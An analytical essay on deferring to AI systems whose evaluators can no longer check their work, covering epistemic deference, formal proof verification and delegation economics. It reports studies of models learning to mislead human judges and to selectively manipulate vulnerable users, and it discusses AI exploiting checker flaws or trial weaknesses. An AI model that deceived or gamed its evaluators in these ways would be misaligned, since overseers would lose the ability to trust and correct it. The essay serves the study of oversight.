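# Deferring to AI judgment when its evaluators can no longer check it

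## From checking the work to trusting the worker

To defer is to adopt another's judgment because of who or what gave it, without assessing the grounds for it. A man who needs a hernia repaired cannot tell good surgical technique from poor, and he is unconscious during the operation, so he judges the surgeon by where she trained, how many of these operations she has done, and what his own doctor thinks of her. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, adds the examples of lawyers and auditors, whom others trust with little grasp of their reasons. AI systems now do some work that the people responsible for it cannot judge well either. Whether people trust these systems as they trust surgeons, and whether they should, are questions for philosophy and economics as much as for AI safety.

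Here, the evaluator is the person or body that judges an AI system's work and decides how much the system may do, such as a programmer, a hospital or a regulator. The competence gap is how far the system's ability at a task exceeds the evaluator's. The gap depends on the evaluator as well as the system, so a program may read X-rays far better than a patient but only as well as a radiologist.

Discretion is the range of decisions that a person or system may make without prior approval. It often accompanies deference, which concerns what one believes rather than what one lets another do. A patient may fully accept a diagnosis and still refuse the operation. A manager may think a subordinate is wrong and still let her go ahead because the decision falls within her job.

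An epistemic authority is a source much better placed than oneself to find the truth in some domain. Lange uses a fuller definition by the philosopher Christoph Jäger, which adds that the authority must be able and prepared to help the other person toward the truth, and that the person must correctly believe so. Authority in this sense depends on who is relying on it. A second-year medical student can be an authority on the kidney for most of her relatives without being an expert, since an expert has to surpass most people in the community.

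Philosophers disagree about whether a machine can qualify as an authority. Some say an authority needs beliefs and the ability to communicate reasons, which would exclude a system that has neither. Others say it only needs to be in a superior position for getting at the truth. Lange takes the second view because some AI systems already serve as authorities, which he counts against the accounts that require beliefs. Jäger's words "able, and prepared" matter whichever side is right, because a source that knows a great deal but is not disposed to pass it on accurately is not an authority for anyone.

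An evaluator can examine what a system produces or examine the system itself. A software company checks the work when a programmer reads each change its AI coding system proposes before the change goes into the product. It trusts the worker when it accepts changes unread because few earlier ones broke anything and tests of the system showed no sign that it hides mistakes. Checking a sample of the work is often enough. Trust in the worker can also rest on a great deal of evidence, but that evidence is about the system's competence and motives rather than about each output.

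### Hardwig's argument

The philosopher John Hardwig gave a well-known defense of trusting the worker, at least on matters of belief. *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) begins with a list of things he believed without having the evidence, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that his own irregular heartbeat was premature ventricular contraction. He could imagine collecting the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them.

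Hardwig considers a person A who has evidence for some proposition p, and a person B who has no such evidence but has good reasons to believe that A does. He holds that B's belief in p is then rational. B has evidence that A has carried out the inquiry needed to judge p. This does not strengthen the case for p itself, he argues, because that case is exactly as strong after B finds out about A as it was before. And if B relies on A, who relies on someone else, the chain has to end with a person who holds the evidence for p.

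Hardwig then supposes that B has not done the inquiry, is not competent to do it and perhaps never could be, cannot assess A's evidence, and may not even understand it. Hardwig was in this position himself on relativity, since he had struggled with freshman calculus and could not read the books that supported his belief. He still counts such beliefs as rational, mainly because otherwise most beliefs in any complex culture would be irrational, and the more a culture knew, the less rational its members would be.

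Hardwig thinks that a layman who reads up on a matter and judges it for himself will usually make his beliefs worse. With enough talent and effort, anyone can stop depending on a particular expert, but a person who tried to do this with every expert would end up with crude and untested opinions about nearly everything. Hardwig concludes that "rationality sometimes consists in refusing to think for oneself." Vetting the expert doesn't remove the dependence either. A patient who suspects that his doctor is incompetent would generally have to know what doctors know in order to confirm it. He should ask other doctors, but then he has to trust their opinion of the first one. He can also raise objections, though only someone with the expert's training can tell whether an objection is any good.

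Scientists depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig's example is a particle physics paper with 99 authors that reported 47 sightings of "charm" particles. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and others had already spent about as long on the equipment. Five groups in different regions then divided the analysis. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in the paper. All were experimentalists, so none could have made the changes to physical theory that the result might require.

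One step in the argument is open to dispute, because learning that a reliable expert believes p should raise one's confidence in p, which makes it evidence for p in the ordinary sense. Hardwig anticipated this objection and answered that when two experts disagree, only their own reasons count against each other, and a bystander who sides with one of them adds nothing. He also observed that most of his conclusions need only the weaker premise that B's reasons depend on A's. That premise is enough to show the danger, which is that B inherits any mistake A has made and is badly placed to notice it.

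Hardwig allows the layman some grounds for refusing to defer. The expert may have a stake in the outcome, may be lying or unwilling to admit an error, or may be covering for colleagues. These suspicions carry more weight from a layman than from a peer, because peers can test the expert's arguments and will discover the bias, while the layman can only accept or refuse them. If experts disagree and the layman cannot rank them, he has to suspend belief or choose one expert on grounds he admits are not rational.

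These qualifications matter more when the expert is an AI system. An evaluator who cannot test a system's arguments is in the layman's position, and so has to worry about its motives more than a peer would. Hardwig's patient also lives among many doctors who can assess one another, but if an AI system surpasses every human expert in a field, no human can serve as C. The evaluator then has to ask other AI systems or find evidence other than expert opinion.

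### When the quality of the work shows

The need to trust the worker varies with the task, and a classification from economics helps to sort the cases. Phillip Nelson distinguished search goods from experience goods in 1970, and Darby and Karni added credence goods in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973). Buyers can judge a search good, such as clothes, by inspecting it before they pay. They learn the quality of an experience good, such as wine, only by using it. Both examples come from *The Economics of Credence Goods*, by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter. With a credence good, buyers often cannot verify the quality even after consuming it (Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, 2020). Darby and Karni's typical case was repair work, according to *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006).

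Surgery can be a credence good in the strictest sense. *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts*, an economics paper on sellers who diagnose the need for their own services, gives the example of an unnecessary appendix removal, after which the patient is as well as if the operation had been needed. New brake shoes likewise work equally well whether or not the old ones were worn. A bad outcome can also be misleading. A wisdom tooth may start to hurt even though it was in perfect condition at the last check-up, so the pain does not prove that the dentist neglected anything.

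Some tasks given to AI systems are checkable, meaning that an evaluator can confirm the result with acceptable effort and expense, either at once or after a delay. He can look at a logo before using it, and he can have a computer verify certain mathematical proofs even if he can't follow the mathematics. He can judge a forecast of next month's sales once the month is over. Waiting to find out is safe only if using faulty work would do little harm, which is more likely with a bottle of wine than with a bridge. A security review that reports no flaws in a program is hard to check even afterward, because if no break-in follows, the program may have been sound or nobody may have attacked it.

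How much a buyer has to take on trust depends partly on his own expertise. A mechanic who takes his car to another garage can look at the old brake shoes and see whether they needed replacing, so the repair is much less of a credence good for him than for a neighbor who isn't a mechanic. Similarly, as an AI becomes more competent than its evaluator, he may have to take on trust work that he used to inspect, unless there is still an easy way to test the result.

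Competition among sellers may not prevent fraud. Chiu and Karni (2020), in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, modeled a market in which customers lack the expertise to assess the service they need, before or after buying it, and proved that the market has no equilibrium free of fraud. The suppliers in their model deal with customers for gain, so the result applies to AI only to the extent that the system, or the company that sells it, stands to gain from work the evaluator did not need or did not get.

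### Bostrom's principle of epistemic deference

Hardwig wrote about human experts. The philosopher Nick Bostrom applied a similar idea to machines in *Superintelligence* (2014). He defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. His principle of epistemic deference holds that a future superintelligence's beliefs would be more likely than people's to be true, and that people should therefore defer to its opinion "whenever feasible" (p. 211).

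Bostrom hedges the middle step, which holds only "probably" and "on most topics." The advice applies only where deferring is feasible, and the EA Forum's *Principle of epistemic deference*, a short reference entry, describes the whole principle as a heuristic. He makes the argument while discussing which values to give a superintelligence. Because he worries that people may be mistaken about what is right or even about what they want, he considers specifying the values indirectly and letting the system work out part of them, which it would do better than people.

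Earlier in the same book, Bostrom warns that a superintelligence need not share human values and might pursue goals that lead to human extinction. This warning is compatible with the principle only because a system's beliefs and statements can differ. A system could hold true beliefs on almost every subject and still report false ones when that served its goals. Evaluators have access to the statements, so the greater accuracy of a superintelligence's beliefs is a reason to adopt what it says only if there is separate reason to think it reports them honestly. Hardwig made the same exception for human experts who act in bad faith.

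As of December 2026 no AI system meets Bostrom's definition, but in some fields the competence gap is already wide. The strongest systems often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI has solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. In 2025 Lange wrote that few systems would easily qualify as epistemic authorities, and he cited a 2024 survey that listed competition-level mathematics among AI's weaknesses. That assessment of mathematics is now out of date. However, Lange's standard also requires continuing checks on reliability and a way for users to notice when they should stop deferring. Methods for monitoring AI systems are still imperfect, so a system may be far more competent than its evaluators and still fail that standard.

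### Whether people do, and whether they should

Whether people give AI systems more discretion once they can no longer check the work is a separate question from whether they should. Experiments and records of use can show how people behave, but whether they should grant that discretion depends on the reasons for it. Evaluators might stop checking because it has become tedious or expensive. Their trust would then have grown without better grounds, since they had learned nothing new about the system. Evaluators may also make the opposite error and keep overriding a system, replacing its answer or action with their own, when its judgment is better. Lange warns against both blind deference and irrational skepticism.

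Hardwig's and Bostrom's arguments apply only to the part of the second question that concerns what to believe. A person could accept them in full and still want to approve each action before an AI system takes it. In November 2026, AI company leaders were publicly disputing whether people should ever hand over such decisions.

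## Which work a less able judge can still check

Evaluators can often check work they could not have done. A pupil who cannot find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051 can still check someone else's answer, 83 and 97, by multiplying them. A customer who cannot cut a key can test one by turning it in the lock. On tasks like these, an AI system can become far more competent than its evaluators without its results becoming harder to check.

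To check a result, an evaluator needs a standard of correctness, enough skill to apply it, and time. For the pupil, the standard is that the product equals 8,051, the skill is multiplication, and the time is half a minute. As the competence gap widens, evaluators often run out of time first, because a fast system can produce more than they can read. They lack the skill when the work uses methods they never learned or becomes too long to hold in their heads.

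When a standard is exact, as in arithmetic, an evaluator can apply it to the work of someone far more able. Many other standards are only rough signs of what the evaluator wants. For example, an editor may judge a report by whether its sources exist and its argument is coherent. This works well enough until a writer is skilled enough to build a coherent, well-sourced case for a false conclusion.

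In *Math 2.0*, the slides for a public lecture at Caltech, Terence Tao (2026) observes that mathematicians disagree about which mathematics is interesting but broadly agree on what counts as a correct and complete proof. Few other disciplines have a similar standard, so mathematics is a favorable case for evaluators who are less able than the AI they judge.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 open problems. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and reported full solutions to 63% of the 372 and special cases of another 27%. The average result took as much computing as roughly three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. *On mass-produced math* very roughly estimates the cost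 at $100 to $1,000 per result.

Nobody could read the manuscripts at that rate. One is 199 pages long and concerns the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The day after the release, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs so far. One proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimization problems are hard to solve even approximately. Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had been working toward a proof for as long as he had known her. She found the paper impossible to read without AI help, and when she asked OpenAI's Astra model for the main claims about one component, it pieced them together from all over the text. Few people were better qualified to check that paper, but she too lacked enough time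 and skill.

OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day of releasing them. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. A student can understand a sign error once someone points it out, but a reader has to follow a long proof to find one in it. By October 10 another 14 proofs had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues call normal for frontier mathematics research. So few people had worked through the papers that these corrections are a poor guide to how many errors remain.

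None of the three withdrawn manuscripts came with code in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. About 45% of the 722 did, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean. Leech and colleagues put the share with a complete Lean certificate at 42%. OpenAI had warned about the rest in its release notes, quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026): "some of the unformalized results could have issues."

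The presence of Lean code did not guarantee that Lean had checked a paper's main theorem. Xena counts 290 theorems with code, and for about 38 of them, or one in eight, the code does not even state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did. One manuscript contains a claimed proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary from partway through the paper.

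### What a proof checker does

The mathematician Thomas Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a formal proof is one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Proofs in journals skip steps that a trained reader can fill in. In Lean, the author writes the theorem and then its proof as code. Lean expands the proof into elementary steps, and a small program called the kernel tests them against fixed rules. If any step breaks a rule, the kernel rejects the proof, so a sign error that invalidated an argument would stop the code from compiling.

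Lean's kernel applies the same rules whether a professor or an AI system wrote the proof. The result doesn't depend on the author's motives or on whether the proof came from insight, guesswork or a vast automated search. An evaluator who relies on Lean therefore needs to trust the formal statement of the theorem and the kernel, which is small enough for specialists to examine closely, but not the author.

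Until recently, few results had formal proofs because people had to write them by hand. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years and some 500,000 lines, according to Hales. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, for which its system had generated 13 million lines in 11 days. Jarrahi (2026), in *What Happens to Domain Expertise as AI Expands Across Domains?*, argues that AI has made knowledge easier to produce but no easier for experts to understand or verify. For formal proofs, he is right about understanding but wrong about verification, which AI has also made much easier.

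Lean's kernel can still contain mistakes. In August 2026, Lean's creator, Leo de Moura, published a post-mortem on a soundness bug, a flaw that could let a false statement pass. An AI system under pressure to produce a proof might find and use such a flaw. Xena's author thinks Lean code is still an important signal if someone first runs certain tests on any code an AI system wrote. For many of OpenAI's papers, nobody had systematically run these tests by mid-November, although the author had no reason to expect failures.

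One of these tests is to compile the code. Anthropic asked Xena's author to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, but the author's computer soon ran out of memory. The author declined to vouch for the work until Anthropic provided temporary access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, where the code compiled. For proofs of this size, outside evaluators may need to borrow equipment from the company whose work they are checking.

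### Whether the statement says what was meant

Lean confirms that the proof establishes the statement in the code, but somebody still has to judge whether that statement is the theorem mathematicians had in mind. Fermat's Last Theorem holds that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. Xena gives a Lean version that looks right but is false because it allows a, b and c to be zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

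That slip would do little harm, since a false statement has no proof and the author would soon get stuck. A slip that made the theorem too easy to prove would be worse. Suppose the code required n to be both at least 3 and less than 3. No number meets both conditions, so the statement would be vacuously true, and Lean would accept a very short proof of something labeled Fermat's Last Theorem.

A mathematician who knows Lean would notice either mistake in two lines of code. The theorem in the 199-page paper on the zeta function takes nine lines to state and uses a definition from mathlib, Lean's main library, so Leech and colleagues see little room for rigging. Longer statements are harder to check. In one formalization, just stating the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, takes more than 10,000 lines beyond what mathlib contains.

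The company Axiom has formalized the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The theorem's statement relies on definitions in about 5,600 lines of AI-generated code, including definitions of the "sporadic" groups, which fit none of the general families on the list. Xena's author has not met anyone who claims to have checked those definitions carefully, and considers the existence of Axiom's proof by far the best evidence that the statement is right. The proof is some evidence, because if a definition described the wrong group, the real one would probably be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and have no proof. But a definition loose enough to let extra groups onto the list would make the theorem easier to prove, so the proof would not reveal that error.

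Even when the formal statement is right, the written argument may be wrong. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up when an outside force acts on the fluid, and published it along with a Lean version. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, report that the Lean proof does not correspond to the one in prose. They point out that an AI system can change the meaning of what it translates so that the code compiles. The theorem in the code is still proved, but this gives a mathematician no assurance about the argument in prose.

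The three mathematicians also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any computational problem, including deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. This rules out a method for translating every possible text faithfully. It is much less of an obstacle for a specialist comparing nine lines of code with a theorem she already knows.

### Whether anyone understands the result

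Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, believes results that Lean has verified but describes this belief as basically an appeal to authority. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), he writes that he does not know OpenAI's results are true until he has studied them and convinced himself. He borrows an example from the mathematician David Bessis. Someone who doubts that a straight line crosses a circle at most twice may try to picture a third crossing, and failing to do so will convince her, an experience that a certificate does not provide.

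Friedman is right that accepting a certificate is a form of deference, because the reader has not assessed the proof. But it is much safer than deferring to the AI system that wrote the proof. The reader relies on the kernel and on whoever examined the statement. Anyone with a large enough computer can also repeat the test, whereas Hardwig's layman could only ask more doctors.

In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, the mathematician Henry Cohn (2026) gives a more practical reason to care about understanding. He thinks people can't just ask mathematicians for the answers they need and leave the explanations to them, because people who lack crucial understanding can't work out what they need to know. His argument also applies to proof checkers. Lean can check an answer, but a person who doesn't understand the subject may have asked the wrong question, and the certificate won't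 show this.

### Tao's cancer treatment

Tao gave his lecture three days after OpenAI's release. In his post about the lecture, he criticizes an excessive emphasis on having AI solve open problems, and he proposes a future in which AI tools help sustain the mathematical community and the role of mathematical understanding in real-world applications. During the lecture, he asked the audience to imagine a cancer treatment produced by an AI system. It has a formal certificate of correctness and has passed a phase 3 trial, the large test in patients that usually comes before approval, but no human understands how the system found it. Tao asked how comfortable people would be taking it.

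Critics replied that Tao had missed the point, because a patient with stage 4 cancer would of course welcome the treatment. The computer scientist Jessica Hullman (2026) recounts the exchange and defends Tao in *Verification Is Not Knowledge*. She thinks the key issue in the scenario is that the AI system may have passed the trial by exploiting a weakness in it.

The critics are right about the patient, who has little to lose. Doctors already prescribe drugs that nobody fully understands, such as lithium for bipolar disorder. A trial compares people who received a treatment with people who did not, which is informative even without a theory of why the treatment works.

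A regulator deciding for a whole population has more reason to worry. Trials last a limited time and enroll selected patients, and many cancer trials measure tumor growth instead of survival, which takes longer to observe. A system that searched for any drug that would pass a trial might find one that holds tumors back for two years but damages the heart in the fifth. Human developers can exploit a trial's weaknesses too, but a more competent system could find more of them. The formal certificate would not rule out such a drug, since a proof can only be about a mathematical model of the disease. Whether patients' bodies behave like the model has to be checked separately, just as someone has to check that Lean code states the intended theorem.

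Hullman warns that defenders of human understanding lose the argument once they accept that it is separate from results, because it then seems optional next to a cure. She is concerned with what happens when something goes wrong. She uses "accountability" to mean being answerable for a claim, able to describe what it rests on, and able to respond when someone challenges it. If patients on Tao's treatment began to fall ill, doctors who did not understand it would have trouble deciding whether to lower the dose, stop the drug or look for a contaminated batch. They could ask the AI system, but they could not check that answer either. This is a good reason to want understanding before a treatment is widely used, but a weaker reason to withhold the drug from someone who will otherwise die within months.

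### Strategy, research direction and policy

Even Tao's treatment was tested in a trial, but much of the work that people might want from a highly competent AI system can't be checked with a trial or a proof checker. Suppose a company asks an AI system whether to expand into Brazil. Its directors may disagree about whether success would mean profit in three years or market share in ten. Even if they agree, the outcome will depend on exchange rates and competitors' decisions, and nobody will see what would have happened if the company had made the other choice.

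The directors can check parts of the advice by looking up the tariffs, confirming that the cited market research exists and redoing the arithmetic in the sales projections. Even if all of this is right, the recommendation could still be bad because the system gave too much weight to one consideration and too little to another. These checks catch careless errors but reveal least about the system's judgment, which is what the directors consulted it for.

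Choosing a research direction presents the same difficulty, even in mathematics. Lean can check a proof, but no program can check whether the theorem was worth proving, and mathematicians themselves disagree about that. Tao argues that while proofs were scarce, solving problems was a largely accurate proxy for more valuable long-term goals. Now that AI has made proofs abundant, he thinks the proxy has diverged from those goals and that optimizing blindly for it does harm. If a laboratory let an AI system choose its research direction, it could verify every theorem the system proved and still not know whether the system had chosen well.

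Long-range policy is hard to check mainly because its effects take so long to appear. A judge can check a weather forecast within days, but the full effects of raising the retirement age appear only after decades, when the officials who approved the change have left. The government will also have tried only one of the possible policies, so it can't directly compare the result with the alternatives.

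Whether work can be checked also affects how AI develops. According to Tao, AI companies prioritized mathematics partly because its results are objectively verifiable, and AI performs much worse on tasks that are subjective or depend on real-world interaction. If he is right, very wide gaps in competence between AI and its evaluators have opened first in a field where the evaluators can still check the work. Their success in mathematics is weak evidence of how well they could check AI's work in strategy or policy.

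The competence gap between evaluators and an AI system can also widen if evaluators become less skilled while the system stays the same. Jarrahi notes that defining a problem and verifying an answer both take expertise in the field, and he asks whether students and new employees who have grown up with AI will develop enough of it. If they don't, tasks that their predecessors could have checked will have to go unchecked or be checked by someone else.

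### Training on human approval

When there is no firm standard, evaluators can judge an answer by whether it seems good to them. AI companies have widely used such judgments in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In a standard version, people compare or rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the first model is then trained to give answers that the second model scores highly. This method rewards correct answers only to the extent that people can recognize them, and it also rewards anything else that makes an answer more persuasive.

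In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained language models with a standard RLHF procedure and asked people to judge the models' work before and after training, usually with three to ten minutes for each item. The models answered questions about long passages of text and wrote computer programs. The researchers already knew which answers were correct, so they could check the judges' verdicts.

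After the training, the models were better at convincing the judges but no better at the tasks. The rate at which judges accepted wrong work rose by 24.1% for the reading questions and 18.3% for the programs. The models had learned to defend wrong answers with selected or invented evidence. Some of their programs were partly wrong yet passed every test the judges devised, and their code had become harder to read. Nobody had told the models to mislead anyone. The researchers also tried to detect deception from the models' internal activity, but the technique they used, which had worked on models that others had deliberately trained to deceive, did not work on these.

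The models were small and are now more than two years old, so the percentages do not describe current systems. The judges were also short of time, and the experiment does not show how many of the errors they would have caught in an afternoon. But the mechanism needs only a judge who makes mistakes and a training process that rewards whatever the judge approves, so it does not depend on the size of the model. The researchers could measure the damage because they had chosen tasks with known answers, which nobody would have had for business strategy or long-range policy.

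Later in 2024, Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained models on feedback from simulated users (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*). Even when only 2% of the users were open to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving appropriately with everyone else. An evaluator who read a small random sample of the models' conversations would probably have found nothing wrong.

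## Why discretion grows when checking fails

Evaluators who can no longer check an AI system's work well often have an incentive to let it do more, though they could instead let it do less. The incentive arises because correcting the system and inspecting its work both tend to bring less benefit as it becomes more competent than its evaluators. Simple arithmetic shows how strong this incentive is and when it disappears.

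### When an override helps

Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to decide whether X-rays show a fracture. The system is right 98% of the time, and the doctor who reviews its answers is right 80% of the time. Their errors are independent, so the doctor is no more likely to be wrong when the system is wrong. The table gives the results for 1,000 images, both for this system and for a weaker one that is right 70% of the time.

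| Out of 1,000 images | System right 98% of the time | System right 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 784 | 560 |
| Only the system right | 196 | 140 |
| Only the doctor right | 16 | 240 |
| Both wrong | 4 | 60 |

The doctor and the better system disagree about 212 images (21.2%), and the system is wrong about only 16 of these (7.5%). If she overrides it every time they disagree, she corrects 16 mistakes and introduces 196. The hospital then always uses her answer, so its accuracy falls from 98% to 80%.

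She disagrees with the weaker system about 380 images, and the system is wrong about 240 of them, or 63%. If she overrides it every time they disagree, accuracy rises from 70% to 80%. In general, if the reviewer is right with probability r and the system with probability s, she is more likely to be right when they disagree if r(1 − s) > s(1 − r), which simplifies to r > s. She should override the system only on cases where she is more reliable than it is.

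The doctor's 80% is an average over many images. If she knows that a patient broke the same wrist as a child, she may be 99% reliable about that one image and should overrule the system. But a reviewer who cannot tell which cases she judges better than the system does best by never overruling it, so her review changes nothing.

These results depend little on the assumption that errors are independent. Even if the doctor were right about all 20 images that the better system got wrong, the system would be wrong in only 20 of 220 disagreements, or 9%. The rule's assumption that both kinds of mistake are equally bad matters more. If half of the images show fractures and missing one is 20 times as bad as treating one that isn't there, a 7.5% chance that the system has missed a fracture is enough to justify overriding it.

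The hospital could also send the disagreements to a specialist. The 212 images include 16 of the system's 20 errors, so she would find one error for every 13 images. If the system were right 99.9% of the time, she would have to examine about 250 images to find each error, and the hospital might decide that the review was no longer worth her time.

### When a check is worth its cost

A check is worth making when p × q × L > c. Here p is the chance that the work contains an error, q is the chance that the check finds an error if there is one, L is the loss that finding it prevents, and c is the cost of the check. The formula ignores false alarms.

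Suppose 2% of the changes that an AI system makes to a company's software contain a serious error, and each error would cost $10,000. A reviewer finds half of these errors, and each review costs $50. A review saves an average of 0.02 × 0.5 × $10,000 = $100, so it is worth doing. The company then buys a better system, which makes a serious error in only 0.5% of its changes, but its code is so intricate that the reviewer finds only one error in ten. A review now saves an average of $5, so it is worth doing only if an error would cost more than $100,000.

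The company is right to stop reviewing, and it is better off than before. Each change used to cost it an average of $150, made up of $50 for the review and $100 for errors the reviewer missed. With the new system, it skips the review and loses $50 on average. But suppose the code had become harder to read without becoming more reliable. A review would then be worth $20, so the company would still stop reviewing, but its average loss would rise to $200 per change. The system would have gained discretion only because the reviewer had become worse at catching its mistakes.

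The company may struggle to tell these situations apart, because it sees only the errors that reviewers find. With the better system, reviewers find an error in 0.05% of changes. That rate would be the same if the system still made errors in 2% of changes and reviewers caught only one in forty of those errors.

More capable systems also get larger tasks, which raises L. If the company lets the new system rebuild its payment software, a serious error might cost $2 million. Even a check with a one-in-ten chance of finding it would be worth $1,000, assuming errors were no more likely than in a small change. They probably would be more likely, which makes the check worth more, but it would also cost more because there is more code to read. A company that had good reasons to stop reviewing small changes could therefore make an expensive mistake by treating large projects the same way. L is small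 if the company can undo an error cheaply, and Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, say that tasks with irreversible effects, such as deleting a database, call for stricter controls than tasks like drafting an email.

The person who decides whether to check may also bear little of the loss. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task herself, give it to an AI system and check the result, or give it to the system without checking. In the main example, the worker is right 75% of the time and the system 65%. The worker gains 8 from a success and loses 6 from a failure, while her employer gains 14 or loses 12. Suppose she cannot spot the system's errors, and the effort of doing the task herself is equivalent to a loss of 2.5. She gets 2.0 on average if she does the task and 3.1 if she hands it over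 without checking, so she hands it over. Her employer's average result falls from 6.75 to 4.9.

A more reliable system can leave the employer worse off. A faster worker, whose effort costs only 1, does the task herself when the system is right 65% of the time but hands it over when the system reaches 70%, and her employer's result falls from 7.2 to 6.2. The employer benefits from the handover only once the system is right about 74% of the time. In this example, the employer loses from the switch to unchecked AI work only while the system is slightly less reliable than the worker. When the system is far more competent than the worker, the danger is rare failures that harm the employer much more than they harm her.

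Estimates of q for real reviewers are hard to find. Huang and colleagues derive one from data on a clinician who read 38 chest X-rays with and without AI help. Working alone, the clinician was right about all 14 possible findings in 17 cases. With the system's help, the clinician was right about all of them in 15 cases, and the system by itself was in 14 cases. In their model, this means the clinician caught about 9% of the system's errors. But the estimate rests on a difference of one case between the system alone and the clinician using it, so the true figure could easily be several times higher.

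### Approving without deciding

A manager who has to approve every decision may still decide very little. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. For example, a chief executive can reject any project a division proposes, but she may approve nearly all of them because she knows much less about them than the division does.

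In their model, a principal (the manager) and an agent (her subordinate) face several projects that look the same until someone investigates. The principal's favorite is worth B to her, and the agent's favorite is worth αB to her on average, where α measures how far their interests agree. She learns what the projects are worth with probability E, and the agent learns this with probability e. If she is informed, she picks her own favorite. If only the agent is informed, she approves his proposal, because some projects are so bad that picking one blindly would be foolish. The agent then has real authority even though she could overrule him.

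She gets B if she is informed and eαB on average if she is not, so becoming informed is worth (1 − αe)B to her. Suppose B is $100,000 and α is 0.9. If the agent has a 50% chance of learning what the projects are worth (e = 0.5), she should be willing to spend up to $55,000 to find out for certain. If he always learns it (e = 1), the information is worth only $10,000 to her. As the agent becomes more competent, she has less reason to study the projects, so she less often knows enough to overrule him.

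The same can happen when a manager asks an AI system for three expansion plans and signs one of them. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies Aghion and Tirole's distinction to AI and argues that a system can acquire real authority by proposing the options and framing the trade-offs, even if managers keep the right to sign off. A rule that a person must approve every decision is therefore weak evidence that people are in control. Aghion and Tirole suggest counting how often superiors overrule their subordinates, though they warn that a subordinate may hold back proposals he expects to be rejected.

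Their model fits AI systems only in part. In the model, delegating helps because the agent works harder to gather information when he knows that nobody will overrule him. This even makes it worthwhile to give a superior more subordinates than she can supervise well, since they can then count on her not to interfere. But there is little reason to expect an AI system to work less hard because a person may reject its proposal. People who supervise dozens of AI agents are overloaded because the agents are cheap and fast, and this overload does not improve the agents' work.

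The model also assumes that the agent's favorite project is never worse for the principal than doing nothing. Aghion and Tirole mention in a footnote that an agent with formal authority might sometimes impose very bad decisions, which would make α very negative. An uninformed principal should then reject every proposal rather than approve blindly. Whether it is sensible to approve an AI system's unchecked proposals therefore depends on its motives as well as its competence.

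### How much bias ignorance can justify

Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, asks when a principal should hand a decision to a better-informed agent whose aims differ from hers. In the simplest version of this trade-off, the principal's loss is the square of the distance between the decision made and the best one for her. Suppose a shop owner has to order winter coats. The best number varies around her estimate with a standard deviation of 30. Her buyer knows the best number exactly but always orders 10 too many.

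If she lets the buyer decide, her loss is his squared bias, 10² = 100. If she decides alone, her average loss is the variance of what she does not know, 30² = 900, so she should let him decide. If she knew the trade well and the standard deviation were only 5, her average loss from deciding alone would be 25, and she should keep the decision. The two losses are equal when his bias equals her standard deviation, so the less she knows, the larger the bias she should tolerate.

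If the buyer also makes random errors with variance v, the expected loss from letting him decide is his squared bias plus v. The largest tolerable bias is then the square root of 900 − v, which is one way to measure how much better his estimates are than hers. As an AI system becomes more competent relative to its evaluator, the evaluator should accept a larger known bias. The comparison can be more complicated when the agent knows only part of the truth. Agastya, Bag and Chakraborty (2014), in *Communication and authority with a partially informed expert*, show that neither keeping nor delegating authority is always better in that case, even when the agent's preferences are arbitrarily close to the principal's.

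The owner could instead ask the buyer for his estimate and subtract 10. But if he expects this, he will add another 10, and she will learn to subtract more. Eventually she can believe only rough advice, such as "order a lot." Dessein therefore finds that delegating is better than asking for advice as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to the principal's uncertainty. He also finds that keeping a veto usually leaves the principal worse off unless the conflict is extreme, because an agent who fears a veto has reason to propose whatever will be approved, and his proposals then reveal less of what he knows.

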